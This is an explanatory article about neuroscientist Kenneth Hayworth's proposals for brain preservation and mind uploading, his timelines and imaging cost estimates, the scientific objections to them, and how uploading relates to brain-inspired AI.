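# Kenneth Hayworth's views on mind uploading, artificial intelligence and a posthuman future

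## What does Kenneth Hayworth propose, and what is mind uploading?

Kenneth Hayworth is a neuroscientist who builds machines for mapping the circuits of the brain. He is also president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes research into keeping whole brains intact for a century or more. He proposes that doctors chemically preserve the brains of dying patients who want it, and that a later generation scan those brains and run them as computer simulations, each with the memories and personality of the person who died. This scanning and simulation is called mind uploading, and nobody has yet done it to a human.

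Hayworth worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before he took up neuroscience. While studying for a doctorate at the University of Southern California, he built a brain-slicing machine in his garage that, according to a profile in The Chronicle Review, changed how laboratories prepare tissue for electron microscopes. His thesis research was on how human vision represents the relative positions of objects. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, co-invented an automated process that collects brain slices on tape for imaging, and became a senior scientist at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus in Virginia, according to his biography, the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Kenneth Hayworth*. Song (2026), in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, still places him at Janelia. Hayworth started the foundation in 2010, and its *BPF Advisory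 Board* lists John Smart as co-founder and vice president.

His recent public work is mostly about memory. He runs Aspirational Neuroscience, a community of neuroscientists that offers $100,000 for decoding a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synapses. A panel discusses this challenge in Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025). The Carboncopies Foundation's *Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize* (2025) announced an online session on candidate papers, which he co-hosted in July 2025. He had set out the larger plan in a 2010 essay, and in a paper, a letter and a talk in 2018.

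### Uploading, emulation and the connectome

In *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects*, Hayworth told Muehlhauser that an upload would have "the same memories, intelligence, personality, and consciousness as the original". Researchers often call much the same goal "whole brain emulation". Hayworth told Muehlhauser that he prefers "mind uploading", though he uses both terms. In *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (2018), he says he uses "emulation" rather than "simulation" because he means a fully working substitute for the original brain.

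An upload would be built from the connectome, a complete map of the brain's neurons and the synapses, or junctions, through which they signal to one another. Connectomics, the field that makes these maps, still works at small scales. Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*, reports that a consortium of 127 institutions took six years to map the pinhead-sized brain of a fruit fly. A Harvard-led team cut a cubic millimetre of human brain into more than 5,000 sections and collected 1,400 terabytes of images. The volume of a whole human brain is over a million cubic millimetres.

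There are two main ideas for turning a living brain into a running copy. In scan and copy, technicians would preserve, slice and image the brain, destroying it, and then simulate what they found. In gradual replacement, they would swap parts of a living brain for artificial ones, one after another, so that awareness is never interrupted. Hayworth firmly favors scan and copy. In *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), he lists gradual transfer among the "unrealistically complicated" procedures that people demand because, in his view, they have a mistaken idea of the self.

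### The procedure of 2110

The same essay describes a woman's upload in 2110, when Hayworth expects the operation to be about as ordinary as laser eye surgery was in 2010. Surgeons anaesthetize her, open her chest and connect her blood vessels to external pumps. The pumps first send in glutaraldehyde, a poisonous fixative that prevents decay by bonding the proteins in her cells together. They next send in osmium tetroxide, which fixes the fats, and then heavy-metal stains such as uranyl acetate, which bind to cell membranes and make them visible under an electron microscope.

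Next, the pumps replace the water with ethanol, the ethanol with an organic solvent, and the solvent with rising concentrations of liquid plastic resin. At the same time, tubes through holes in the skull circulate the same liquids around the brain. A 60 °C oven hardens the resin. Technicians then remove the skin, muscle and bone, leaving the brain and spinal cord inside clear, amber-coloured plastic.

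Heated diamond knives cut this block into strips 100 micrometres thick, which thousands of electron microscopes image in parallel. A microscope images the surface of a strip, then an ion beam removes the top five nanometres to expose the next surface. Each strip goes through these steps 20,000 times. The process destroys all of the original tissue and produces a three-dimensional picture of the whole brain and spinal cord at a resolution of five nanometres in every direction (a synapse is typically about 100 nanometres wide).

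A computer then traces the connections of every neuron through the picture and estimates the type and strength of each synapse. To turn this wiring diagram into a working simulation, Hayworth has the map "interpreted in light of the last 100 years of neuroscience knowledge", a step that involves most of the unsolved science. The plastic also preserved the roots of the nerves that once led to the woman's muscles and senses, so engineers can connect the simulated nerves to the motors and sensors of a robot body. When they start the simulation, she opens her new eyes, and after some weeks of practice and adjustment she is used to the body.

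The engineers start her simulated neurons in a state like that of a patient waking from profound hypothermia and circulatory arrest, a real operation used for some brain aneurysms that surgeons cannot otherwise reach. The surgeons cool the brain until its neurons stop communicating and halt the blood flow for up to an hour. Patients have gone on to lead high-functioning lives, which Hayworth takes as proof that a person can survive a complete stop in brain activity. The operation is good evidence that a brain can restart after such a stop, but weaker evidence that a person can survive as a copy, because the surgical patient wakes up with the same neurons. For the claim about copies, Hayworth relies on his theory that memories make the self.

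He called the steps "straightforward extrapolations from current technology", and he has some laboratory results to support this for slicing and imaging. In a talk transcribed in the Carboncopies Foundation's *Mapping Connectomes with Ion Beam SEM* (2018), he showed fly brains that he had cut into slabs 20 micrometres thick with a heated, lubricated diamond knife. Several ion-beam microscopes imaged the slabs in parallel, and a computer stitched the images together. Fine nerve fibres could still be traced across the cuts. He also said that no existing technique could do this for a human brain.

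### Why preserve now and upload later

The woman of 2110 is preserved and uploaded in one operation, but the procedure doesn't require this. Hayworth wrote that a plastic-embedded brain would not change for thousands of years, so someone could stop after the oven and leave the slicing to a later century. The core of his case is that people could be preserved now and uploaded once the technology exists. In the 2018 talk he called uploading "overwhelmingly difficult" and thought it might not arrive before the next century, but he called preservation "easy" and said every hospital could already offer it.

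The argument works because preserving a brain requires much less knowledge than running one. Hayworth (2019), in *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize*, reduces the matter to two questions: whether uploading is possible in principle, and which structures and molecules must survive to preserve memories and personality. If uploading is possible in principle and some method demonstrably keeps those features, he sees a moral argument for offering it to terminal patients, even though nobody can yet read what it stores. The argument depends heavily on the second question, and Hayworth grants in the same document that the existing evidence, though he finds it compelling, is nowhere near proof.

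Hayworth's proposal resembles cryonics, the practice of storing dead bodies or brains at very low temperature in the hope that future medicine will revive them. But Hayworth does not aim for biological revival. He cares whether the information in the brain survives, which electron microscopes can already help check.

### Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation

The foundation held a contest based on this standard. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf pledged $100,000 for a method that would keep a whole brain's synaptic connections traceable for at least a hundred years. Aurelia Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy, then at 21st Century Medicine, won the prize with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation.

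Song recalls that neuroscientists could fix a brain almost instantly but couldn't keep it for a century, while cryonicists could keep one indefinitely but used antifreeze that dried out and crushed the tissue. Song fixed the brain first so that the antifreeze could be added slowly. Operators pump glutaraldehyde, the fixative, through the blood vessels for about 30 minutes, then raise the antifreeze concentration to about 65 percent over the next four hours, at room temperature. The brain can then be cooled to −135 °C, becoming solid without forming ice. A fixed brain stays stable for months without cooling, but molecules that the glutaraldehyde did not bond, such as membrane fats, slowly drift. Hayworth had changed his mind about cold storage. In 2010 he favoured preserving brains in plastic and counted "untrustworthy low-temperature storage" among the faults of cryonics.

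Hayworth checked the entry himself during a three-day session at the company. He watched Song preserve, cool, rewarm and process a rabbit and a pig, and he put tamper-proof stickers on the samples before leaving them unwatched. Back at Janelia, he cut and imaged pieces from randomly chosen regions at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres. He and Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist, then traced neurons through the images. The rabbit brain won $26,735 in 2016, and the pig brain won $80,000 in 2018.

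Hayworth said of the rabbit that every neuron and synapse looked "beautifully preserved across the entire brain". The judges saw good preservation in every sample they took and inferred the rest, since no one can image a whole rabbit brain at that resolution. The inference is reasonable. The foundation also published the images, which matters because Hayworth set up the prize and was also witness, microscopist and judge. Nobody tried to revive an animal. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* describes the result as a "very, very dead brain" and says that the foundation did not support offering the method to patients.

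Hayworth's position in 2018 was more urgent, though he too attached conditions. In *Letter of support for Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreservation* (Hayworth, 2018), he calls it "profoundly unethical and immoral" to withhold the option from terminal patients and says he would probably choose it himself. He also says it would be a form of doctor-assisted suicide, because the fixative kills. Before any hospital offered it, he wanted researchers to test the full procedure on animals or donated human bodies and publish the results for the wider medical community to review. He also wanted each patient's brain scanned for poorly perfused regions, and needle biopsies examined under an electron microscope after a cycle of cooling and rewarming. The consent form would have to state that no known method can retrieve the preserved information. Two years earlier, in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *The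 prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics*, he had answered with a "steadfast NO" when asked whether cryonics companies should start using the method at once.

In a paper from the same year, Hayworth illustrates these safeguards with a fictional story. A man learns in 2030 that he has Alzheimer's disease, chooses preservation in 2032, before the worst of the decline, and wakes in 2098. After the preservation, an outside organization tests the result and reports to the hospital, the regulator, the family and the insurer, which pays only if the preservation is good.

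Later work on human bodies suggests that "easy" was too strong. The animals used to win the prize were alive under anaesthetic when the procedure began. The law does not allow this with people, as Hayworth complained in 2010, so preservation can start only after legal death. Song, who now runs the preservation company Nectome, began on a 46-year-old donor about 90 minutes after he died. She calls his the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen, but Hayworth reviewed the images and did not think the connections were traceable. Song now thinks preservation must begin within about twelve minutes of death. She reports that a pig brain preserved after death, with surgery completed in four and a half minutes, appears traceable. Adapting the technique to the legal circumstances took nine years, compared with the nine months she spent on the original.

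McKenzie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 334 American physicians for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*. The physicians' median estimate of the probability that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough neural information for a future revival was 25.5 percent, and 47 percent found revival implausible. For patients who combine preservation with assisted dying, 44 percent favoured starting the procedure before the heart stops and 29 percent opposed it. These are guesses, because most physicians have no special knowledge of the question, and they cannot replace the technical review that Hayworth asked for. They do suggest that many physicians would not dismiss the idea outright.

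### The virtuous cycle

Hayworth also has a strategic reason for putting preservation first. In the Carboncopies Foundation talk, he imagined a distinguished neuroscientist, middle-aged or elderly, who understands how hard uploading is and knows he will die before anyone achieves it. Hayworth remarked that people tend to call a thing impossible when it can happen only after their own death. Preservation would give them a personal stake. He described a "virtuous cycle" in which more people wanting to preserve their brains would lead to more funding for research into what uploading requires. The findings would strengthen the evidence that uploading can work, which would persuade more people to choose preservation.

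Song credits the $100,000 prize with inspiring her protocol and leading to millions of dollars of investment, and Costandi recounts that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018 to join Nectome's waiting list. But this money was for preservation, and Hayworth's argument depends on money also reaching the people who study how to read a stored brain. His memory-decoding prize is an attempt to bring money to that research. If work on the prize showed that a static connectome was unreadable, he expects that researchers would develop ways to label the missing molecules as well, but the result might just as easily discourage people. His own safeguards also slow the cycle, because he is counting on interest from patients who have a real choice, and he does not want hospitals to offer that choice until the testing and review are done.

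## When does Hayworth expect the first human upload, and on what grounds?

Hayworth expects the first human upload no earlier than about 2050, and he says it could come as late as the next century. He gave his most detailed forecast in his 2018 talk to the Carboncopies Foundation, which included dates and a price for the steps leading up to it. To support this forecast, he worked out in some detail how to image a whole brain, but he said he had no time to go through the neuroscience needed to interpret the images.

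### The dates he has given

In his 2010 essay, Hayworth wrote that uploading would probably be commonplace by 2110 and that preserved people might wake "as soon as 2100". He based these dates on where existing technology was heading, not on a calculation. Electron microscopes could already image brain tissue at five nanometres, though far too slowly for a whole brain, and simulations of brain circuits were improving.

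He still held to 2110 two years later, when Goldstein (2012) reported the prediction in *The Strange Neuroscience of Immortality*. The article quotes Hayworth saying that ion-beam microscopes could map an entire human brain with "an Apollo or Manhattan Project budget". Hayworth also told Goldstein that he had become "jaded" about whether brain preservation would happen in his lifetime, and he blamed the resistance of other neuroscientists.

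*Ken Hayworth* (Danaylov, 2013) lists Hayworth's "skepticism towards curing aging and mind uploading" among the topics of a January 2013 interview, along with his optimism about chemical preservation. Hayworth was campaigning for uploading at the time, so he most likely doubted that it would arrive soon enough for people then alive. That would explain why he called preservation a "lifeboat". Air & Space Magazine's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space* gives his age as 43, which dates the article to about 2013 or 2014. The journalist's wording puts the most optimistic scenarios of Hayworth and of Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who founded the Carboncopies Foundation, at 50 years or more.

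In 2014 Hayworth told Muehlhauser that it was "ludicrous" to expect significant progress towards emulating a human brain within a decade or two. But he thought researchers could build a "connectome observatory" in ten years, given enough money. They would stain a whole mouse brain, cut it into cubes about 50 micrometres wide, and image any cube they chose on a farm of hundreds of cheap ion-beam microscopes.

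The 2018 forecast has more steps. Hayworth warned that it might be "overly optimistic by a factor of two or three", so the last two columns of the table show each wait, counted from 2018, multiplied by two and by three. In the table, 2022 stands for his "early in the next decade" and 2090 for "late [in] the century".

| Milestone | Hayworth's estimate in 2018 | Twice the wait | Three times the wait |
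|---|---|---|---|
| Memory decoded from a small connectome | about 2022 | 2026 | 2030 |
| Mouse uploaded | about 2038 | 2058 | 2078 |
| Human connectome imaged | about 2048 | 2078 | 2108 |
| First human upload | 2050 at the earliest | 2082 | 2114 |
| Uploading within reach of ordinary people | about 2090 | 2162 | 2234 |

He placed the imaging of a whole mouse connectome between the first two steps but gave no year for it. He offered mid-century as the earliest date for a human upload, so 2082 and 2114 are also earliest dates. In the same talk, he said uploading might have to wait for the next century, which fits the stretched timeline better than the original.

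A year later, in the prize document, Hayworth expected neuroscience to succeed "late this century or early in the 22nd century" and called a demonstration of revival "many decades, perhaps even centuries away". *The case for brain preservation*, London Futurists' notes to a 2024 podcast with him, describes people being uploaded "in due course" but gives no date. Over these years his central guess has stayed close to 2100, and he has said little about what would make him change it.

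### The imaging arithmetic

In 2018 an American programme, which Hayworth thought had cost about $100 million, was paying three groups to map one cubic millimetre of cortex, and all three were struggling. A mouse brain has 450 times that volume, and a human brain more than a million times.

Hayworth thought no existing method could scale up to a human brain. Some microscopes image ultrathin slices, but a human brain would yield millions of them, each fragile enough to tear or fold. Ion-beam microscopes don't need these slices, but their beam strikes at a glancing angle and can clear only a strip less than 50 micrometres wide. That is too narrow for the fastest microscope available, a Zeiss model with 91 electron beams and a field of view more than 200 micrometres across.

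He therefore proposed a new method. A hot knife would cut the brain into about 5,000 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick and mounted on its own silicon wafer. A broad ion beam, aimed from above, would strip ten nanometres off a slab, a robot would carry the wafer to a multibeam microscope to image the new surface, and the wafer would then go back for more milling. A slab needs up to 2,000 of these passes, so the whole brain needs about 10 million. (The slab count is a little low. Five thousand slabs make a stack 10 centimetres deep, and a human brain is some 16 or 17 centimetres from front to back. The imaging time depends on volume, so it stays the same.)

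Hayworth estimated that one multibeam microscope could image a mouse brain in about a year. A human brain, at a million cubic millimetres, has roughly 2,200 times the volume of a mouse brain, at 450, so imaging it at the same speed would take about 2,200 machine-years. His own figure was several thousand machines running for several years. Three thousand machines running for three years, for example, would come to 9,000 machine-years, about four times as much. He didn't explain the gap, but he may have been allowing for breakdowns and for moving the wafers around.

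An earlier estimate, in Air & Space Magazine, was that the job would take "a million electron microscopes running in parallel for ten years" at the same ten-nanometre resolution. The quotation appears to be Hayworth's, although the article names no speaker. The estimate comes to 10 million machine-years, about 4,500 times the 2018 result, because he assumed much slower microscopes. At ten nanometres, a million cubic millimetres contains 10²¹ image points, which a million machines could cover in ten years if each recorded about 3 million points a second. To finish a mouse brain in one year, a single machine must record about 14 billion points a second without a break. Even with 91 beams sharing the work, each beam would have to record points about 50 times faster than a machine in the earlier estimate. Hayworth noted that Zeiss was developing microscopes with hundreds of beams.

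The Wellcome Trust's planning suggests that his imaging speed was very optimistic. In costing a mouse connectome in 2023, the Trust assumed 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay informed by discussions with more than 50 researchers. That is 100 machine-years for a brain Hayworth had expected to image in one. The two plans involve similar amounts of imaging, because the Trust expected 500 petabytes of images, about what ten-nanometre resolution produces at one byte per point. At the Trust's rate, a human brain would take some 220,000 machine-years, or 10,000 microscopes running for 22 years.

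Hayworth said he got his figure of $10 billion for the first human upload by comparing the imaging plant to a modern semiconductor factory, where robots move wafers between machines. Elsewhere in the talk he said "tens of billions", on the scale of the Apollo programme. The larger sum is easier to defend, because the cost of an imaging factory doesn't include tracing the neurons, working out what they do, or running the simulation.

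He had also barely begun to test the milling. After failing for several years to get the broad beam to work, he had built a small rig, and he showed one volume that spanned three sections, each 1 micrometre thick.

### How the milestones have fared

Hayworth expected a convincing proof of memory decoding early in the 2020s, but his $100,000 prize was still on offer in December 2025, according to Brain Inspired. The delay is within his margin of error, which runs to about 2030. In *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, Middlebrooks names the five experts who discussed the prize, including Koene and researchers from Google and the Allen Institute. One panellist guessed that neuroscientists would struggle to read any memory even from a complete mouse connectome.

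Others on the panel wanted to start with something simpler, such as a zebra finch's learned song. A researcher might try to work out from the wiring how many syllables the song has and how long each one lasts, which would require only a small part of the brain. The panellists disagreed about how finely a researcher must measure each synapse. Knowing whether it is large or small might be enough, or decoding might need many more gradations. They also worried about telling a memory apart from the ordinary differences between two brains.

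The simplest way to find a memory, looking for a tightly wired group of cells, now looks less promising. Koene (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, presented a study by Marco Uytiepo and colleagues, who reconstructed the synapses of mouse neurons involved in a memory. Neurons that had been active together showed no strong preference for connecting to one another, so researchers will probably need a better theory of what to look for.

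Mapping has gone better. In 2012 Hayworth's immediate goal at Janelia was the connectome of a fly, and two large teams have since produced one. FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton, published the connectome of an adult female's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers the brain and nerve cord of a male. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that three groups were struggling with in 2018 has now been reconstructed, with recordings of activity from the same tissue, though Schons reports that people are still correcting the reconstruction.

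Nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution, and the ten years that Hayworth allowed for his observatory ran out in 2024. He had made that estimate conditional on funding, which didn't come on the scale he wanted. The US National Institutes of Health started a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. If it keeps to that schedule, a mouse upload in 2038 would leave about five years to get from the infrastructure to a working mouse. That seems very unlikely.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

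Not everyone in the field is working toward a mouse connectome, either. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the FlyWire map, told The Transmitter that he plans smaller comparative projects, which he prefers to another "Mount Everest" (*Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026).

Tracing has changed the most. In 2014 Hayworth called the lack of automated tracing the one thing holding back all of connectomics, because software made so many mistakes that it took large numbers of people to correct them. He expected sharper images, better staining and better algorithms to remove the need for human tracers. The Wellcome Trust still estimated that human proofreading of a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for the imaging. Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, a program trained to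 recognize what real neurons look like and reject implausible joins. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, which would reduce the Trust's proofreading estimate to between $90 million and $260 million.

That is affordable for a mouse. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so even the reduced cost would exceed $100 billion. Hayworth's budget works only if computers do practically all of the tracing, as he predicted they would. Many experts think this is close, according to Schons, but the panel on Hayworth's prize was still discussing proofreading as a major bottleneck in late 2025.

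Schons's own forecast is that a human brain emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, with a margin of error of 20 to 50 more years. This is close to Hayworth's forecast, but Schons thanks Hayworth in the acknowledgements, so the two may not be independent. Schons, however, expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains and to resemble no one in particular. He treats copying an individual's memories and personality as a further, more speculative step, while Hayworth counts it as part of the first upload.

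### Is the wiring enough?

All these dates are based on the assumption that a map made with electron microscopes contains the information needed for a simulation. Several neuroscientists doubt this, including two who were on the advisory board of Hayworth's foundation.

Anthony Movshon of New York University told Goldstein that biologists had known the complete connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* for more than 25 years and still had only a faint understanding of its nervous system. Some chemicals make the worm respond one way and others make it do the opposite, yet the same circuit carries both signals. Olaf Sporns, the board member who named connectomics, said that a complete map of someone's circuits would not let him "read it like a book". David Eagleman, also on the board, compared a connectome to a street map of Manhattan, which does not show what people are doing inside the buildings.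 He thought a copy might require knowing the state and position of individual proteins.

Michael Hendricks, who studies *C. elegans*, made a similar case in *MIT Technology Review* in 2015. He argued that a synapse on the map shows that two neurons may affect each other but reveals almost nothing about how. In *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth answered that nobody would have to work this out from the map alone. Decades of separate experiments would establish how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and the map would then show how they were arranged in one particular brain. For example, he argued that enough is already known about the retina's cells that a map should reveal whether a given cell responds to light or to darkness at the centre of its field. Electron microscope images also show the size of each synapse, which is a guide to its strength.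 He thought this might be enough with the knowledge available "by the year 2100 or 2200".

Hendricks replied with an example from his own field, in which worms learn to avoid a taste when one form of the insulin receptor moves to a particular set of synapses. He knew of no evidence that the shape of the cells or their connections changes, though he believed nobody had checked with an electron microscope. The lead developer of the prize-winning preservation method suggested that Hendricks was using "connectome" to mean a diagram of which neurons connect, while Hayworth meant everything that an expert with full knowledge of how neurons work could infer from detailed images.

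This distinction settles part of the argument, and the worm's receptor is a good test of the rest. If the receptor leaves no visible trace, two worms could look identical under the microscope but remember different things, and no amount of general knowledge would let us tell them apart. Hayworth accepts that exceptions may exist and cites one possible case in the prize document.

Since 2024, work on flies has given his argument some support. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of the whole fly brain from its wiring and from whether each connection excites or inhibits. When they fed signals for sugar into its taste neurons, the model's activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. INB's *Institute Research Recognized at Society for Neuroscience 2025* (2025) reports that this work was nominated for the Aspirational Neuroscience Award. Koene (2024), in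 *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, presented a second study, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues. They built a network from the fly's visual wiring, trained it to detect motion to fill in properties missing from the map, and used it to predict the activity of real neurons. Both results suggest that wiring plus general knowledge can predict much of a circuit's activity. But they concern circuits that all flies share, and neither recovers anything that an individual fly had learned, as an upload would have to.

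Hayworth has a second reply in case structure alone is not enough. He told the Carboncopies Foundation audience that the missing information would almost certainly be the density of ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical signals, on certain classes of neurons. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation leaves the brain unstained, so technicians a century from now could rewarm it and tag whichever proteins turn out to matter. The microscope would detect the tags during the same scan.

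This is a strong reason to preserve first and argue about the details later, provided the proteins survive in a form that the tags can recognize. Glutaraldehyde can make that difficult, because it often blocks the antibodies that laboratories use as tags. Labelling technology is improving in ways that help Hayworth's case. A panellist from the research organization E11 Bio told Brain Inspired that the group could read 24 proteins in a sample while also tracing the shapes of its neurons. Schons warns, however, that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. Hayworth's estimate of one machine-year for a mouse brain covers only the shape of the tissue, so each round of extra labelling would add to the time and cost of the first upload.

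## How does Hayworth relate mind uploading to advancing AI?

Hayworth has said very little about AI itself, but he has talked at length about how the mind works and how well scientists must understand it before they can copy it, and these views have implications for AI. He gave his fullest account in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

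### The mind as a computation

Hayworth treats the mind as a computation that the brain carries out. He told Muehlhauser he was "already totally convinced" that people can understand the brain as a mechanism precisely enough to upload someone. He wants engineers to start from the best available theory of memory, intelligence and consciousness. For that theory he turns to ACT-R, a computational framework from cognitive science that the psychologist John Anderson developed.

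A researcher who builds an ACT-R model gives it two kinds of knowledge: "chunks", which are stored facts, and "productions", which are if-then rules that act on the facts. A model of a student learning algebra might start with the fact that 12 divided by 3 is 4 and a rule for removing the number in front of an x. The model solves equations, and it also has to predict which mistakes students make, how long they take and how much they speed up with practice. As it works, it adjusts the weights of its rules and memories by trial and error, and it forms new rules and memories. Each rule takes 50 milliseconds to run, and researchers may not change that number to suit their data.

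Hayworth thinks neuroscience needs something like this. Explaining the mind by neurons alone, he says, would be like explaining Microsoft Word by describing its transistors. He argues that a complete theory of how the brain produces a mind must include at least four levels of description:

1. Philosophical theories of consciousness and the self.
2. Cognitive science models of how people control their own thinking, such as ACT-R.
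3. Artificial neural networks that model memory, perception and learning from reward.
4. Electrical and molecular models of real neurons.

He considers the link between the second and third levels one of the weakest, and he has focused much of his research on it. In a 2012 paper, he made a first attempt to show how neural networks could carry out ACT-R's symbolic steps, using a type of network that recalls a whole memory from part of it. He told Muehlhauser that this research had led him to concrete predictions about the technology needed to preserve, scan and simulate a brain.

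Muehlhauser noted that ACT-R didn't seem to appear in two neuroscience reference works totalling about 2,900 pages. Hayworth replied that it belongs to cognitive science, where he counted 1,035 publications, and that most neuroscientists he had met had never heard of it. When Muehlhauser asked for a surprising prediction that had come true, Hayworth named ACT-R's early division of learning into facts and skills, which later became well established. A rival framework, SOAR, treated all knowledge as rules and lost favour.

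But Hayworth also said that nobody should judge ACT-R by its novel predictions, because its purpose is to summarize what cognitive scientists have found, and its developers change it when it turns out to be wrong. That approach is reasonable for a research programme but less reassuring as a guide to what an upload must contain, since engineers would use the theory to decide which parts of a brain they could leave out.

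Progress in AI has weakened one of his arguments for ACT-R. He told Muehlhauser that models at this level were "really the only place to look" for explanations of how humans understand language or solve problems. Large language models have since learned to do both without hand-written production rules. They may not do it the way people do, so Hayworth could still be right about humans. But engineers did not need a theory like ACT-R to get intelligent behaviour from neural networks.

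### The dispute with the roadmap

Hayworth attended the 2007 workshop that led to *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, the 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In an early section headed "Little need for whole-system understanding", Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that researchers could emulate a brain without knowing how the whole system works, if they had a database of low-level information and the local rules by which the brain changes from moment to moment.

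Hayworth told Muehlhauser that he agreed with most of the report and thought this approach was technically possible, but he seriously doubted that anyone would succeed that way. He expected scientists to understand the brain deeply at every level well before they had the technology to upload a human.

Hayworth thinks philosophers prefer exact low-level copying because it requires the fewest assumptions, while someone trying to build an upload needs a theory. He drew an analogy with flight. Before aeroplanes existed, a philosopher could point to birds and argue that heavier-than-air flight must be possible, even if engineers had to copy the flapping. The argument was sound, but it didn't help the Wright brothers, who needed to understand lift, drag and thrust.

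He also gave a deliberately controversial example. Several types of neuron in the cortex inhibit its main excitatory cells, which limits how many can be active at once. Hayworth doubted that a future upload would include these inhibitory cells in any detail, because a programmer could more easily enforce the limit with a direct rule. He conceded that the cells might matter in some other way, but he thought researchers would know for certain by then, because the necessary experiments are much simpler than uploading a person.

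Koene has moved towards the same position. In Brain Inspired's *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth* (2021), he said it was "a bit naïve" to suppose that researchers could scan enough, put the mechanisms together and end up with a working brain. They have to check the result, and to check a model of a person's hippocampus, a region involved in memory, they must already know a good deal about how a human hippocampus works. Koene still thought the scan could supply the details specific to that person.

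### Could the same knowledge produce AI first?

If Hayworth is right that understanding the brain comes before uploading, somebody could use that understanding to build a brain-like AI before anyone has been uploaded. This is an inference from his premises that he didn't draw in the interview. Uploading requires the brain's general methods of learning and thinking as well as the contents of one person's brain, which someone must preserve, scan and trace, while an AI developer needs only the methods. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes three routes to human-level AI: building it from scratch, basing it loosely on the brain, and emulating a brain. Hayworth's route to an emulation would give developers most of what they need to build AI based loosely on the brain.

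Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes this case in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He compares the source code of two imaginary uploads. One is an enormous list of neurons and their measured properties and connections that nobody can interpret. The other looks like a complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning algorithms and sensible variable names, into which programmers have loaded one person's knowledge and desires from a brain scan. Byrnes expects only the readable kind to work. If so, a developer could leave out the scan and train the algorithms on something else.

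Byrnes thinks that any period with uploads but no other brain-like AI would last a couple of years at most, unless something strange happened. He also worries that people might modify readable uploads, for example by giving one a cortex with ten times as many neurons, or by replacing all its innate drives with a desire to maximize a company's share price.

Hayworth doubts that anyone can make a file that runs a person's mind but that nobody can read, because neurons behave in too many odd ways for researchers to characterize them all without knowing what those behaviors are for. He would prefer to be wrong, because a file that ran one smart, kind person and could do nothing else would, he says, be "a pretty great situation" for safety. People could run many fast copies and let them take their time over building safe AI.

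One of his examples is the release of milk during breastfeeding. Every few minutes, certain neurons fire together and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. A programmer could write that as a single rule, but neuroscientists seem to have needed decades to reproduce the pulses from the properties of the cells, partly because the cells release chemicals from dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. In another example, an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating a new food learns to avoid that food. The neurons involved undergo chemical changes that last three to eight hours. A researcher who assumed that only the last few seconds mattered could get data that made no sense.

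The examples support Hayworth's side of the dispute with the roadmap, and they also show how much neuroscience his plan requires. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes suggests that the brain probably does some useful things in ways that are practically inscrutable. An AI developer can skip those parts if something simpler does the job, but someone trying to preserve a person's identity has less freedom to skip them.

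One reply to Byrnes comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes at length. Hanson argues that evolution designed the brain to process signals robustly, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be largely isolated from the rest of it. Artificial ears and eyes already work because of this isolation, and Hanson expects the same for the rest of the brain. If he is right, engineers could emulate each type of cell without understanding the whole brain. But Hanson allows up to a thousand years to learn enough about cells, so his argument shows that the roadmap's method may be possible but gives little reason to think it would succeed sooner than AI.

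Byrnes also cites the failure to emulate the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, as evidence against that method, but he doesn't think this settles the question. The researcher known as Davidad worked on uploading the worm and remains hopeful about a human project. Byrnes wrote his post mainly in response to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of Davidad's plan in which Sandberg took part.

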